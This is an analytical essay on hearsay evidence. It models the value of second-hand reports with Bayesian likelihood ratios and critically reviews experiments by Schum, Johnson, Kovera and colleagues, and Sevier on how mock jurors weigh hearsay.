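The rarity of the reported fact matters too. Suppose the jury is deciding whether the driver neglected his car. Bad brakes turn up in 40% of neglected cars and 10% of others, while a wheel about to come off turns up in 4% of neglected cars and 1% of others. Knowing either fact for certain would multiply the odds of neglect by 4, but the jurors have only the mechanic's word. If his hit and false-positive rates are the same for both faults, his report of bad brakes multiplies the odds by about 2.2, and his report of a loose wheel by only 1.2, because loose wheels are so rare that most of his warnings about them are false alarms. Schum and Martin's equations show that this holds generally, so the rarer the reported event, the more credible the source must be for the report to carry the same weight.

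### What each retelling costs

Suppose that when the mechanic makes the remark, the passenger passes it on with probability 0.9, and that when he doesn't make it she reports it anyway with probability 0.05, because she misheard him or wants to help the cyclist. The rates for her report are then:

*h* = (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.73

*f* = (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.9) = 0.135

The first product in each line covers the remarks he made, and the second covers the ones she invented. The ratio falls from 8 to about 5.4. If she tells a neighbour, who tells a colleague, and each is as reliable as she is, the same calculation applies at each step.

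| People between the mechanic and the jury | *h* | *f* | *L* | Chance of bad brakes, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 67% |
| One | 0.73 | 0.135 | 5.4 | 57% |
| Two | 0.67 | 0.165 | 4.1 | 50% |
| Three | 0.62 | 0.19 | 3.3 | 45% |

Nearly all of the fall in the ratio comes from invented remarks. If the passenger forgot one remark in ten but never invented any, the ratio would stay at 8, because forgetting removes true and false reports in the same proportion. Invention lowers the ratio because it adds reports that are equally likely whatever the condition of the brakes. In a long enough chain, these reports far outnumber the others, and the ratio approaches 1.

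Even if the mechanic were infallible, the ratio for the passenger's report could not exceed 18 (0.9 divided by 0.05). As Schum and Martin put it, a chain cannot be stronger than its weakest link. If the passenger convinced everybody under cross-examination that she had repeated the mechanic's statement perfectly, the ratio would rise back to 8 but no higher.

These calculations assume that each person's mistakes are unrelated to the state of the brakes and anybody else's mistakes, which may not hold in real chains. If the passenger smelled burning brakes on the day of the accident, she might be more likely to falsely remember a warning when the brakes really were bad, and her report would then carry some information that didn't come from the declarant. Schum and Martin also list possibilities that a simple relay leaves out, such as a declarant who never observed the event.

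### What cross-examination adds

So far the mechanic's error rates have been known, but jurors usually have only a rough idea of what sort of people make remarks like his. Suppose that half of mechanics are good, with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, which gives a ratio of 18. The other half are useless. Half the time they say the brakes are going, whatever condition the brakes are in, so their ratio is 1. Assume for simplicity that the passenger repeats the words perfectly.

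An untested remark from one of these mechanics should get a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which is the group's hit rate of 0.7 (the average of 0.9 and 0.5) divided by its false-positive rate of 0.275 (the average of 0.05 and 0.5). This is much closer to the useless mechanics' ratio of 1 than to the reliable mechanics' 18, because the useless ones make ten out of every eleven false reports.

A juror who gives every such remark a weight of 2.5 is discounting correctly. But she is treating two different kinds of mechanic alike, and she could have learned from cross-examination which kind she had. If the brakes were bad in 400 of 1,000 accidents, mechanics will have warned the driver in 445 of the 1,000, and the brakes will have been bad in 280 of those 445, or 63%. A civil jury need only think bad brakes more likely than not, so it will find for the cyclist in all 445 cases and be wrong in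 165.

Now suppose that questioning reveals which mechanics are useless. The jury finds for the cyclist in the 195 cases where a good mechanic gave the warning, and is wrong in 15. It finds for the driver in the other 250, where the warning is uninformative and the chance of bad brakes is still 40%, and is wrong in 100. That makes 115 mistakes, compared with 165 without questioning. Excluding the remarks would be worse than admitting them with or without questioning, because a jury that hears nothing from the mechanic finds for the driver every time and is wrong in 280 cases.

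A higher standard of proof makes the loss more obvious. If the jury had to be 90% sure, an untested remark could never be enough, because it puts the chance of bad brakes at 63% at most. After questioning, the chance would be 92% in the 195 cases where a good mechanic gave the warning. Discounting the remark correctly prevents overconfidence, but it doesn't show the jury which cases those are.

Parties also have some control over which declarants stay untested. A lawyer whose mechanic would do well under questioning has good reason to call him. If the mechanic would do badly, the lawyer may prefer to let the passenger repeat what the mechanic said. If, as a result, 80% of the absent mechanics are useless, the correct ratio for an untested remark drops to about 1.4. The table shows how many mistakes the jury makes in each situation, again starting from 1,000 accidents.

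| Share of mechanics who are useless | Warnings given | Wrong if the judge excludes them | Wrong if jurors discount correctly | Wrong if cross-examination reveals the useless mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 445 | 280 | 165 | 115 |
| 80% | 478 | 232 | 232 | 166 |

In the second row, a correctly discounted remark leaves the chance of bad brakes just under 50%, so admitting it changes no verdicts. But jurors who didn't realise that the lawyer had hidden the weak mechanics would still use 2.5. They would find for the cyclist in all 478 cases and be wrong in 246, which is slightly worse than excluding the remarks. The accuracy argument works here because the jurors don't ask why the mechanic is absent. Their discount would have been correct if the lawyer had not chosen which mechanics to leave out.

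Schum and Martin argue that a party's failure to produce evidence can be at least as informative as testimony. English civil judges must likewise consider whether the party could reasonably have called the declarant. Experiments on hidden declarants have tested whether mock jurors consider this too. When the mechanic is easy to find, a court could also require the party to call him, which would give jurors the missing information instead of only protecting them from its absence.

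### Several witnesses, one source

Suppose two passengers in the same car both testify that the mechanic said the brakes were failing. Each is as reliable as the single passenger in the relay example, so either report alone has a ratio of 5.4. Together their reports have a ratio of about 7.8, because both passengers heard the same man. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 29, which would be right if each passenger had heard a different mechanic and the two mechanics had inspected the car independently. The second passenger's report makes it almost certain that the mechanic said the brakes were failing but does nothing to show that he was right, so even twenty more passengers could not raise the ratio above 8.

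If the chance of bad brakes starts at 20%, the correct ratio raises it to 66%, while the mistaken one raises it to 88%. A juror could make this mistake without being naive about hearsay, since she might have discounted each report correctly before combining them.

Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, worked out the likelihood ratios for several unreliable sources who agree or disagree about the same event. Schum and Martin's later equations also allow for one witness influencing another, for instance by telling him what to say. Their experiment examined how people combine testimony. Twenty students at Rice University spent five and a half weeks assessing written evidence in twelve invented criminal cases, giving more than 16,000 numerical answers in total. Schum and Martin compared each student's overall estimate for a piece of testimony with the value implied by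 that student's more detailed answers about it, such as how likely the witness would be to say this if it were false.

In four of the cases' evidence pairs, two witnesses of about equal credibility said the same thing. When students gave one overall figure for each witness, they tended to give the second as much weight as the first. This is double counting, because hearing something again should add little once jurors are fairly sure it happened. The students' detailed answers implied a much lower weight for the second witness, typically between about a sixth and two-thirds of the first's. They apparently understood the overlap but didn't allow for it unless the questions pointed it out.

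Students had even more trouble with contradictions. In 57 of 120 assessments, they either gave no weight to a witness who contradicted an earlier one or treated the contradiction as support. Again, their detailed answers were in the right direction.

These students' double counting suggests that jurors could be misled by a story that reaches them through several people. The evidence is indirect, because the students did not have to weigh witnesses who were all known to be repeating one declarant. Some people might be more careful when the common source is obvious, or less careful if hearing a claim from several people makes it feel well supported.

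### How people discounted unreliable reports

Psychologists in the early 1970s studied what they called multistage inference, in which people reason from a report to an event and then from the event to a conclusion. Some of this work had military sponsors, because intelligence analysts constantly receive reports from doubtful sources. Johnson and Halpin, for example, developed Bayesian models that could be used to build aids for analysts.

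Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, tested 22 American soldiers who had just trained as image interpreters. They had to imagine two urns of 100 balls, one mostly red and the other mostly blue in the same proportion. The experimenter would toss a coin to choose an urn and draw one or five balls from it, and an agent would report the colours. The soldiers knew how often each agent told the truth, from 60% to 100% of the time. They then said which urn was more likely to have been chosen and gave odds.

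The soldiers lowered their odds with each drop in an agent's reliability, and in 1,320 problems they picked the less likely urn only once. But they used the wrong rule for discounting. Of the 21 soldiers whose answers Johnson analysed, 20 said they had worked out the odds and then multiplied them by the agent's reliability. Their answers fitted a version of that rule much better than they fitted Bayes' theorem.

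The soldiers' rule can go badly wrong, though it sounds sensible. Suppose one urn has 95 red balls and 5 blue, another has 5 red and 95 blue, and an agent reports that a ball drawn from one of them is red. If he always tells the truth, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the mostly red urn. If he tells the truth 60% of the time, the rule multiplies 19 by 0.6 and gives odds of 11.4 to 1. The correct odds are only about 1.4 to 1. An agent who is right 60% of the time about two colours is barely better than a coin toss, so he would often say "red" whichever urn the ball came from, and the rule leaves out the chance that the ball was blue.

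On the logarithmic scale, anyone who believed the odds were 11.4 to 1 would do better to ignore the report completely, since 11.4 is far more than the square of the correct figure, 1.4. With a 90% reliable agent, the rule gives about 17 to 1 when the correct odds are about 6 to 1, which is still an overestimate but is closer to the truth than ignoring him would be.

The soldiers' actual answers were less extreme than this example suggests, because a second error partly offset the first. Even when an agent was perfectly reliable, the soldiers tended to be less certain than strong evidence justified, which psychologists call conservatism. On average, their odds were too low in most conditions and generally too high only for the least reliable agent.

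Johnson describes similar results from earlier work. Schum, DuCharme and DePitts flashed information so briefly that people could not be sure what they had seen. Participants' estimates were too high, and they overestimated most when the information would have been very informative if seen correctly. Snapper and Fryback used sources of known reliability and also suggested that people were multiplying. Another study found that people paid too much for unreliable information.

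These findings are compatible with the claim that people discount hearsay. Johnson's soldiers discounted every unreliable source, and Schum and Martin's students gave testimony less weight when more steps separated it from the question of guilt. But they conflict with the stronger claim that discounting hearsay is enough to prevent overvaluing it. Someone can reduce the odds by 40% because a source is unreliable and still believe that source far too much.

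Nobody tells jurors, however, that a mechanic is 60% reliable, so they can't multiply by a stated percentage. They may ignore him altogether, or they may notice that he had something to sell and treat his remark with more suspicion than the soldiers showed towards a known liar. The urn experiments are most worrying for declarants whose statements are nearly useless, because a lawyer has most reason to keep those declarants out of the witness box.

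Mock-jury experiments can show whether jurors discount hearsay, but not whether they discount it enough. If one group gives live testimony a weight of 7 out of 10 and another gives the same account a weight of 5 as hearsay, the second group has discounted it. Whether 5 is still too high depends on how reliable the absent declarant was, which comparing the two groups doesn't measure.

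## Whether mock jurors give hearsay less weight than live testimony

Mock jurors usually give hearsay less weight than the same account from a live witness. How much less varies a lot between experiments, and the difference is clearer in their ratings of the evidence than in their votes.

### Two early experiments

In 1991 Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos published one of the first experiments on hearsay. Mock jurors read one of several versions of a criminal trial transcript, which contained strong, moderate or weak hearsay, or only an innocuous remark. Landsman and Rakos also varied the strength of the other evidence. According to Sevier, they made the hearsay stronger or weaker by changing how confident the reporting witness was and how well the declarant had been able to see the crime.

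Mock jurors rated strong or moderate hearsay as more important to their decisions than weak hearsay or innocuous remarks. But *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence* (Kovera, Park and Penrod, 1992) reports that they were no more likely to convict after strong hearsay than after none. Landsman and Rakos suggested that this was because jurors are sceptical of hearsay.

Other explanations are possible. People may not know what influenced them, so their ratings of importance may only show what they think should matter. Verdicts can also miss large changes in belief. A juror who goes from 50% to 70% sure of guilt will still acquit if she thinks she needs to be 90% sure.

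An experiment can also miss a real effect on verdicts because it has too few participants. Suppose hearsay raises the conviction rate from 40% to 50%, which would matter a great deal to defendants. With 40 people in each group, a researcher has only about a 15% chance of getting a statistically significant result (usually, a difference large enough that chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time). For an 80% chance, she would need nearly 400 people in each group. So unless an experiment is large, finding no effect on verdicts is weak evidence that jurors ignored the hearsay.

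Landsman and Rakos's experiment is also a weak test of whether jurors prefer live testimony. They varied the strength of the hearsay but, as Kovera and colleagues note, did not test whether people rated it differently from the other evidence. In 2023, Sevier cited Landsman and Rakos's article for the claim that jurors "unambiguously prefer live testimony to hearsay". Experiments that give one group an eyewitness and another group the same facts second-hand support that claim better.

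Miene, Park and Borgida (1992), in *Juror Decision Making and the Evaluation of Hearsay Evidence*, compared hearsay with eyewitness testimony using a videotaped trial. All the mock jurors saw the same circumstantial evidence. Some saw only that evidence, while others also saw a hearsay witness, an eyewitness or both. The two witnesses gave virtually identical facts. As Kovera and colleagues describe the results, mock jurors convicted less often after the hearsay witness than after the eyewitness, and they considered the eyewitness more reliable and more influential. When asked to name the most important evidence, they rarely mentioned the hearsay.

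Adding the hearsay witness did not significantly change the conviction rate, either when the other evidence was only circumstantial or when the eyewitness had also testified. Kovera and colleagues concluded that these jurors seemed to undervalue hearsay.

That conclusion is plausible but not certain. If the hearsay witness was repeating what the eyewitness had told her, jurors should have given her testimony almost no extra weight once he had testified himself. The comparison with circumstantial evidence alone is better evidence for the conclusion, because a good second-hand account of a crime should usually count for something. But a change that is not statistically significant may still be real, for the reason given above. The experiment does show that these jurors did not treat hearsay as equal to eyewitness testimony. If they gave it no weight at all, excluding it would not have changed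 their verdicts.

### Adding more people to the chain

In 2015 Sevier ran what he described as the first study of multiple hearsay. He recruited 149 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and asked them to read about a convenience store robbery. A man in a blue ski cap jumped behind the counter while the clerk was away, took about $300 and ran. The police arrested the defendant two blocks away. He was wearing a blue ski cap and carrying $400.

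In the first version of the case, a stock boy who had been filling shelves a few feet from the thief testified to what he saw. In the second, the store manager repeated what the boy had told him. In the third, the owner repeated what the manager had told him, and in the fourth, the co-owner repeated what the owner had told him. Nobody cross-examined these witnesses, so no lawyer pointed out that the account was second-hand.

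Participants gave a verdict and rated the defendant's likely guilt from 1 to 7. The table shows their answers, along with evidence-strength ratings from Sevier's 2023 replication. The conviction rates are those implied by his statistical model.

| People between the eyewitness and the jury | Guilt rating, 2015 | Conviction rate, 2015 | Evidence strength, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.48 | 72% | 4.09 |
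| One | 4.31 | 57% | 3.23 |
| Two | 3.21 | 45% | 2.88 |
| Three | 2.51 | 21% | 2.15 |

The guilt rating fell with each person added to the chain, and the overall downward trend was far too strong to attribute to chance. Sevier calls each drop significant, but the last one, from 3.21 to 2.51, narrowly misses his 5% significance standard.

People who read the stock boy's own testimony convicted about three and a half times as often as those who read the co-owner's (72% against 21%). Sevier writes that they were "over nine-and-a-half times more likely to convict," but this figure compares the odds of conviction, which were about 2.5 to 1 in the first group and 0.26 to 1 in the second. Reading it as a ratio of conviction rates would exaggerate the effect.

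The comparison between the stock boy and the manager matters most for the hearsay rule, because most hearsay disputes involve only one retelling. The conviction rate fell from 72% with the stock boy to 57% with the manager. Sevier's article gives no significance test for this difference, because he compared every group with the triple-hearsay group. Based on the figures in his model, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The guilt ratings for the same two groups differ much more clearly. So there is good evidence that one retelling made people less sure of guilt, but only weak evidence that it made them less likely to convict.

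It is also hard to tell what the participants were discounting, because no group judged the case without the stock boy's account. We don't know how guilty the defendant would have seemed on the police officer's evidence alone. If he would have scored 3.5, then the owner's and co-owner's versions, which scored 3.21 and 2.51, would have weakened the prosecution's case overall. Lowering the ratings in this way would be a mistake if the only problem were that stories get garbled, since a badly garbled accusation may be worthless but isn't evidence of innocence.

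Participants may also have wondered why the stock boy did not testify, since Sevier's description of the case gives no reason for his absence. It is very strange for a prosecutor to call the co-owner when he could apparently have called the owner, the manager or the boy himself. A juror could reasonably suspect that the boy would be a poor witness. If participants suspected this, some of the decline comes from distrust of the prosecutor, and the decline should be smaller when jurors know that the declarant could not have testified.

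### The replications

The 2023 replication used nearly the same case. Sevier recruited 200 people through Connect, another online service, and analysed the answers of the 156 who passed comprehension and attention checks. This time the police officer also presented blurry surveillance footage, and the eyewitness, now described as an employee, could identify the defendant.

Ratings of the strength of the evidence fell steadily with each retelling, as the table shows. Ratings of guilt fell much less, from an average of 5.42 when the employee testified to 4.85 in the three hearsay groups combined. That drop was about half a point, compared with about two points in 2015. So Sevier replicated the direction of the effect on guilt, but the effect was only about a quarter as large.

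It makes sense that judgments of guilt fell less than judgments of evidence strength in the new experiment. A juror who gives the manager's story little weight still knows that the police found a man in a blue ski cap nearby with $400. The footage may also have helped the prosecution. But the earlier participants knew about the cap and the money too, so it isn't clear why hearsay made so much more difference to them.

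In another experiment in the same paper, a customer saw a theft, called 911 and identified the thief. In one version, the customer testified and the defence cross-examined him. In the other, the 911 operator repeated what the customer had said, and participants learned that he had since died of unrelated causes. Sevier analysed responses from 118 of the 153 people he recruited. They rated the strength of the identification at 5.51 when the customer testified and 4.69 when he had died. Since nobody could blame the prosecutor for the customer's death, the lower rating was probably a response to the evidence itself. The result is not very secure, because although it was significant at the usual 5% level, Sevier notes that it becomes only marginally significant after a correction for making more than one comparison.

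Sevier also based an experiment on Raleigh's trial, in which a nobleman accused the defendant of plotting to kill the king. Some participants read that the nobleman testified and maintained the accusation under cross-examination, while others read that the Crown offered only the nobleman's sworn confession. Among the 122 people analysed, guilt ratings averaged 5.25 with the live testimony and 4.31 with the confession.

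The accuser in this version repeated the charge, as Raleigh had dared Cobham to do. The experiment left out the possibility that the accuser would take it back, as Popham feared. It therefore compares an untested accusation with one that had survived questioning. Jurors should give the second more weight, but how much more depends on how hard the questions were.

### Psychological distance

Sevier explains the discount by psychological distance, an idea from construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that seem further away in space, time, social relations or likelihood. They might think of a can close at hand as a Diet Coke but of one far away as just a drink. Hearsay is distant because the declarant spoke in the past, somewhere else, and jurors hear the words from another person.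 Sevier expects jurors to retain only the most important features of such evidence, and he thinks these include its possible flaws.

This doesn't explain why jurors would then examine the flaws, so Sevier adds a second idea, that a goal can spread from one target to another without people noticing. He relies on an experiment by the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues. People watched a videotaped job interview, some believing the applicant wanted to be a waiter and others a crime reporter. Another man interrupted the interview, either politely or rudely, and the researchers then unexpectedly asked what people thought of him. People who believed the job was for a waiter liked the interrupter better when he was polite, and those who believed it was for a reporter liked him better when he was rude. They seemed to be judging him by the standards for the job, even though he wasn't the applicant.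 Similarly, Sevier suggests, a juror who is assessing a witness may start assessing the absent declarant too.

Bargh's experiment is part of the research on priming, in which small cues are supposed to affect people's behaviour without their awareness. In the best-known example, people walked more slowly after exposure to words about old age. Sevier warns in a footnote that other researchers had struggled to replicate the classic priming experiments and that the findings might call for caution.

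The idea of distance has a different weakness. It could just as easily predict the opposite result. Trope and Liberman say that abstract representations tend to be simpler and more coherent because people leave out details that don't fit. A juror who thought abstractly about the manager's testimony might remember that the man in the ski cap did it but forget that the manager hadn't seen him, and so discount the testimony too little.

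In a companion experiment with 687 people, Sevier found that participants felt closer to a witness who testified than to an absent declarant. But he does not report whether the people who felt more distance also discounted the hearsay more. A simpler explanation for his results is that participants knew the manager had not seen the theft and that stories change when people repeat them. Participants discounted hearsay in these experiments whichever explanation is right, but the explanation matters for predicting whether people will do so in other settings. If they rely on ordinary knowledge about second-hand stories, they have to notice that a story is second-hand before they can discount it.

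### What a simulated trial leaves out

Sevier's experiments used a short written case, in which it is hard to miss that the co-owner heard the story from the owner, who heard it from the manager. In a trial that lasts a week, a witness might mention where he got his information only once, in passing. Readers also can't hear a witness's voice or see his face, and a manager who told the story well might have been more convincing in person. In Miene and colleagues' experiment, however, mock jurors watched a video and still gave the eyewitness more weight. Sevier recommends repeating his own experiments with a videotaped trial or a live re-enactment.

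The comprehension checks, which real jurors don't face, may have made it even more obvious that the witness had not seen the crime. In 2015, participants had to answer questions about who did what, and what evidence there was against the defendant, before they could rate his guilt. They had to correct any wrong answers before going on, which ensured that everybody understood the case.

In 2023, Sevier instead excluded people who failed the checks. This removed 22% of participants from the multiple-hearsay replication, 23% from the 911 experiment and 39% from the one based on Raleigh. Excluding them makes sense because researchers can learn nothing about hearsay from someone who clicks at random. But inattentive people are also the most likely to miss that a statement is second-hand, and some of them end up on juries. The remaining participants may therefore discount hearsay more reliably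 than a real jury would.

Exclusions cause a worse problem if they remove more people from one version of a case than from another, because the groups are then no longer comparable. This does not seem to have happened in the Raleigh experiment, since Sevier's percentages imply that 61 people remained in each group. He does not give the group sizes for the multiple-hearsay replication.

Sevier's samples also differ from the general population. In the 2015 experiment on multiple hearsay, more than two-thirds of the participants were men, although he found no sign that gender affected the answers. The participants' average age was 33, and 58% had a college degree. In the 2023 replication, 80% had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the share among American adults. Samples in other hearsay experiments can be narrower. Kovera and colleagues, for example, used undergraduates. The results don't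 show that people with less education would react the same way, though the task doesn't seem to require a degree.

None of Sevier's participants deliberated either. He replies that the side with a majority on the first vote usually wins, citing Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's 1966 book *The American Jury*, and that jurors rarely change their votes. If so, deliberation should preserve the effect of hearsay and could even enlarge it. At the implied conviction rates of 72% for the stock boy's testimony and 57% for the manager's, about 91% of twelve-person juries would start with a majority for conviction after hearing the stock boy, compared with about 58% after hearing the manager. If every jury adopted the view of its initial majority, the gap of 15 percentage points between individuals would grow to about 33 points between juries.

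Real deliberation is less mechanical than this. One juror can remind the other eleven that the manager wasn't there, which would help if they had overlooked the problem, but she could also misremember and tell them that he was. Sevier agrees that researchers should test how groups handle hearsay, though he doesn't expect deliberation to change much.

He also has a more general reply to people who doubt that laboratory results apply to real trials. He argues that scientists worry when an effect changes direction outside the laboratory, but seldom when it is somewhat larger or smaller. Here, a change of direction would mean that real jurors found hearsay more persuasive than live testimony. This is a good answer to somebody who doubts that jurors discount hearsay at all, because it is hard to think of a reason why a real courtroom would reverse the effect. But it doesn't help much with the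 accuracy argument, which depends on the size of the discount, because real jurors might discount hearsay much less than mock jurors do.

Sevier proposes checking the results against real cases. Researchers could record whether each trial included hearsay, and of what kind, and then adjust for factors such as the charges and the complexity of the case. He wrote in 2015 that nobody had done this. Such a study would be useful but difficult to interpret, because lawyers and judges don't assign hearsay at random. Prosecutors may use it when a witness has died or when their case is otherwise weak, and judges are supposed to admit only certain kinds. Any of these factors could explain a lower conviction rate in trials with hearsay.

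Real cases also would not show whether jurors discounted hearsay by the right amount. Sevier regards a steady decline in weight with each retelling as logical, which is roughly right. But in the earlier example of the mechanic's remark, where everybody in the chain was equally reliable, each retelling reduced the remark's value by less than the one before. A straight-line decline is therefore not obviously correct, and a seven-point scale has no fixed relation to probability. Sevier acknowledges that no study had compared jurors' judgements with a Bayesian calculation of what the hearsay was worth. To make that comparison, researchers would need to know how accurate the declarant and the reporting witness were. They can find out by showing real people an event and checking what those people say about it, as Kovera and colleagues did.

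## Whether mock jurors can tell strong hearsay from weak

Kovera and colleagues measured their witnesses' accuracy by scoring all their answers against a film the eyewitnesses had watched. The eyewitnesses were three graduate students who saw part of *Anatomy of a Murder*, in which a lawyer meets his client twice to discuss a murder defence. They were then videotaped answering questions about the meetings, one after a day, one after two days and one after a week. Six other students played reporting witnesses. Each watched one eyewitness's taped answers, pretending to be in conversation with a friend, and answered the same questions a day or a week later.

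The mock jurors were 162 undergraduates at the University of Minnesota, who had to decide whether a lawyer had made up a defence for his client. All of them watched one eyewitness, who played a law clerk present at the meetings. Thirty-two heard nobody else. The other 130 also watched a reporting witness, who repeated what a second law clerk had told her. None of the 130 saw the second clerk himself. The researchers did not tell the mock jurors how long she had waited before testifying.

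| Witness | Delay | Events recalled correctly | Events left out | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyewitness | One day | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Eyewitness | Two days | 20 | 34 | 3 |
| Eyewitness | One week | 11 | 46 | 1 |
| Reporting witnesses (average of three) | One day | 13 | 43 | 1 |
| Reporting witnesses (average of three) | One week | 4.67 | 52.67 | 1.67 |

Mock jurors noticed the difference between the two groups of reporting witnesses. They rated the quality of the testimony at 4.62 after the short delay and 3.07 after the long one, and the accuracy of the witness's memory at 4.69 and 3.54. The two groups of eyewitnesses differed just as much (30 events against 11), but jurors' ratings of their quality, accuracy and usefulness did not differ significantly. Kovera and colleagues conclude that these jurors could tell accurate from inaccurate hearsay, but not accurate from inaccurate eyewitness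 testimony. They suggest that people may examine hearsay more carefully because they distrust it.

The weak witnesses in this experiment mostly left things out, though, and forgetting is easier to notice than error. A reporting witness who can produce fewer than five of some 57 events is obviously vague, while an eyewitness who recalls eleven may still have enough for a story. The experiment did not include a declarant who gave a full, confident and mistaken account, which would be a much harder test. Mock jurors also rated the more forgetful reporting witnesses lower on character (5.21 against 6.0), although forgetting a conversation isn't a moral failing. They may have been reacting to a poor performance in general.

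Also, only six people played reporting witnesses. For each of the three eyewitness accounts, the person who repeated it after a day got a higher rating than the person who repeated it after a week. If the delay made no difference and the ratings depended only on who was the better speaker, there would still be a one in eight chance of this result. Having more mock jurors watch the same six people would not fix this. The finding is believable, since people do forget, but it is less secure than it might seem from the number of participants.

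The evidence about eyewitnesses is even weaker, because only one person represented each delay. But Kovera and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which jurors also failed to tell good eyewitnesses from poor ones. They see this as a challenge to the law, which trusts jurors to evaluate eyewitnesses but not hearsay. However, it also suggests that jurors would evaluate hearsay poorly, since the declarant is often an eyewitness and jurors who cannot judge an eyewitness they are watching are unlikely to judge an absent one any better.

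Mock jurors rated the eyewitnesses above the reporting witnesses, by 5.36 to 4.19 for accuracy, 5.27 to 4.05 for quality and 6.42 to 4.0 for usefulness. (These figures come from a footnote. The article's summary table prints the likeability scores in the row for usefulness, which makes hearsay look slightly more useful than eyewitness testimony.) The lower ratings for hearsay resemble those in other experiments, but the comparison used the best and worst eyewitnesses, who recalled about 20 events on average, while the six reporting witnesses averaged about 9. Mock jurors could have rated the reporting witnesses lower because they gave less information, not because their accounts were second-hand.

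The verdicts did not vary significantly with the eyewitness, the reporting witness or the delay. But every mock juror had heard an eyewitness, and only about eleven people saw each combination of witnesses, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect.

### Judging the reporting witness instead of the declarant

Defenders of the hearsay rule worry more about the declarant than about a forgetful reporting witness, whom counsel can question. The declarants in Kovera and colleagues' study also varied in accuracy, and a footnote gives the average quality rating for each of the six reporting witnesses.

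| What the declarant had recalled | Reporting witness after one day | Reporting witness after one week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 events | 4.76 | 2.69 |
| 20 events | 3.97 | 2.19 |
| 11 events | 5.13 | 4.38 |

Mock jurors gave the highest rating at both delays to the secondhand account that came from the worst eyewitness. They would have rated it lowest if they could detect a weak declarant through the person repeating him. After a week, its lead over the account from the best eyewitness was statistically significant.

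The differences after one day were small enough to be due to chance, but the witness with the highest rating probably gave the mock jurors fewer correct facts than the others typically did. That witness had heard only 11 correct events and could hardly have repeated more than that. Since the three reporting witnesses averaged 13, the other two must have averaged at least 14.

The mock jurors may have judged the reporting witness rather than the eyewitness. They liked the reporting witnesses who had heard the worst eyewitness much better than those who had heard the best (6.32 against 4.43). A short account may also be easier to repeat fluently. With only one person for each rating in the table, the experiment can't separate the declarant's accuracy from the appeal of the person repeating him. It therefore doesn't show that people prefer hearsay from bad declarants, but it also gives no sign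 that the mock jurors recognised a bad one.

It is hard to blame the mock jurors, because nobody told them how long the declarant had waited before describing the meetings. That is the kind of question a lawyer would have asked him.

Kovera and colleagues' witnesses faced no cross-examination, and the mock jurors heard no warning about hearsay. The researchers argue that cross-examination and a warning would have made jurors even more sceptical. That is plausible for hearsay in general, but being more sceptical of all hearsay would not help a juror tell a reliable declarant from an unreliable one. Cross-examining the witness who repeats the hearsay helps with that only if she knows something about the declarant's weaknesses.

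### Defects that come out in court

Sevier gave his reporting witness this kind of knowledge in his 2015 test of the assumptions behind Tribe's triangle. The 687 participants read about a theft from a music shop. The police had arrested a teenager in a red hat but found the stolen CDs on his friends, who were wearing green hats. The shop's manager did not testify, but a bystander testified that the manager had accused the one in the red hat.

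In the control version, the defence lawyer did not question the bystander. In the other versions, his questions revealed a defect in the bystander, the manager or both. Each participant read about only one kind of defect.

| Danger | Defect in the bystander | Defect in the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | He disliked the defendant and had argued with him | He yelled that he had always hated the boy in the red hat |
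| Ambiguity | He was Swedish and sometimes mixed up English colour words | He had a foreign accent and kept saying "green" before correcting himself to "red" |
| Faulty perception | He was listening to heavy metal through earbuds when the manager shouted | He had left his glasses on the counter |
| Faulty memory | He had misremembered a major detail of the crime | He was unsure whether two or three CDs were missing |

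Participants rated the defendant's likely guilt on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.45 when they read about no defect, 3.88 when only the manager had a defect, 3.64 when only the bystander had one, and 3.13 when both did. The difference between the manager-only and bystander-only ratings was not significant. Sevier concludes that people examine an absent declarant about as closely as the witness in court.

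There is good evidence that participants used what they learned about the manager. Those who learned of defects in both the manager and the bystander gave lower ratings than those who learned only of the bystander's, and the lawyer had questioned the bystander in both versions. The control group is an imperfect comparison because its bystander faced no cross-examination, so some of the drop in the other groups could come from reading a lawyer's attack on a witness.

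Whether they weighed the defects sensibly is less clear. Sevier found no significant difference between the four kinds, yet a manager without his glasses is surely a worse witness to a theft than one who has lost count of the CDs. (Only about 27 people read each version, so comparisons between particular defects are not very sensitive.)

Sevier also varied what the manager said. In one version, the manager yelled that he had seen the one in the red hat steal the CDs. In the other, after time to reflect, he said calmly that he believed the man in the red hat may have stolen them. Sevier wanted to compare an excited utterance, which an American court would admit, with a statement it would exclude. But the second statement was also more tentative, which should have lowered the guilt ratings whatever one thinks of excited utterances. The change had no significant effect on the ratings, even though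 this comparison used most of the participants.

The combined effect of the defects is also odd. A defect in the manager lowered the rating by 0.57, a defect in the bystander lowered it by 0.81, and defects in both lowered it by 1.32, nearly the sum of the two. The effects of defects in the same chain should overlap more than that. If the bystander could barely hear the manager over his music, his report is worth little, and it matters less whether the manager was wearing his glasses. Participants may have been counting problems instead of considering how one affects the importance of the other, although a seven-point scale is too rough to settle it.

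A more serious limitation is that participants learned about every defect. Suppose the manager had left his glasses on the counter and the bystander hadn't noticed. Participants would then have read the same text as the control group, and would presumably have given the same rating of 4.45 instead of 3.88. Defenders of the hearsay rule expect jurors to go wrong when defects are hidden in this way. The control group may have allowed for problems nobody had mentioned, but the manager did not testify in any version, so there is no rating for live testimony to compare with the 4.45.

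Sevier recognises that the lawyer's questions drew attention to the manager's defects, so he left cross-examination out of his multiple-hearsay experiment. But that experiment varied only the length of the hearsay chain. The stock boy saw the same thing in every version, so participants had no weaker declarant to detect.

### Why the declarant is absent

Jurors who know nothing about a declarant's eyesight or honesty can still ask why he isn't in court. A lawyer who could have called him and didn't may be hiding something. American courts also draw this inference. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court reasoned that if a party offers weak evidence when strong evidence is available, "the strong would have been adverse".

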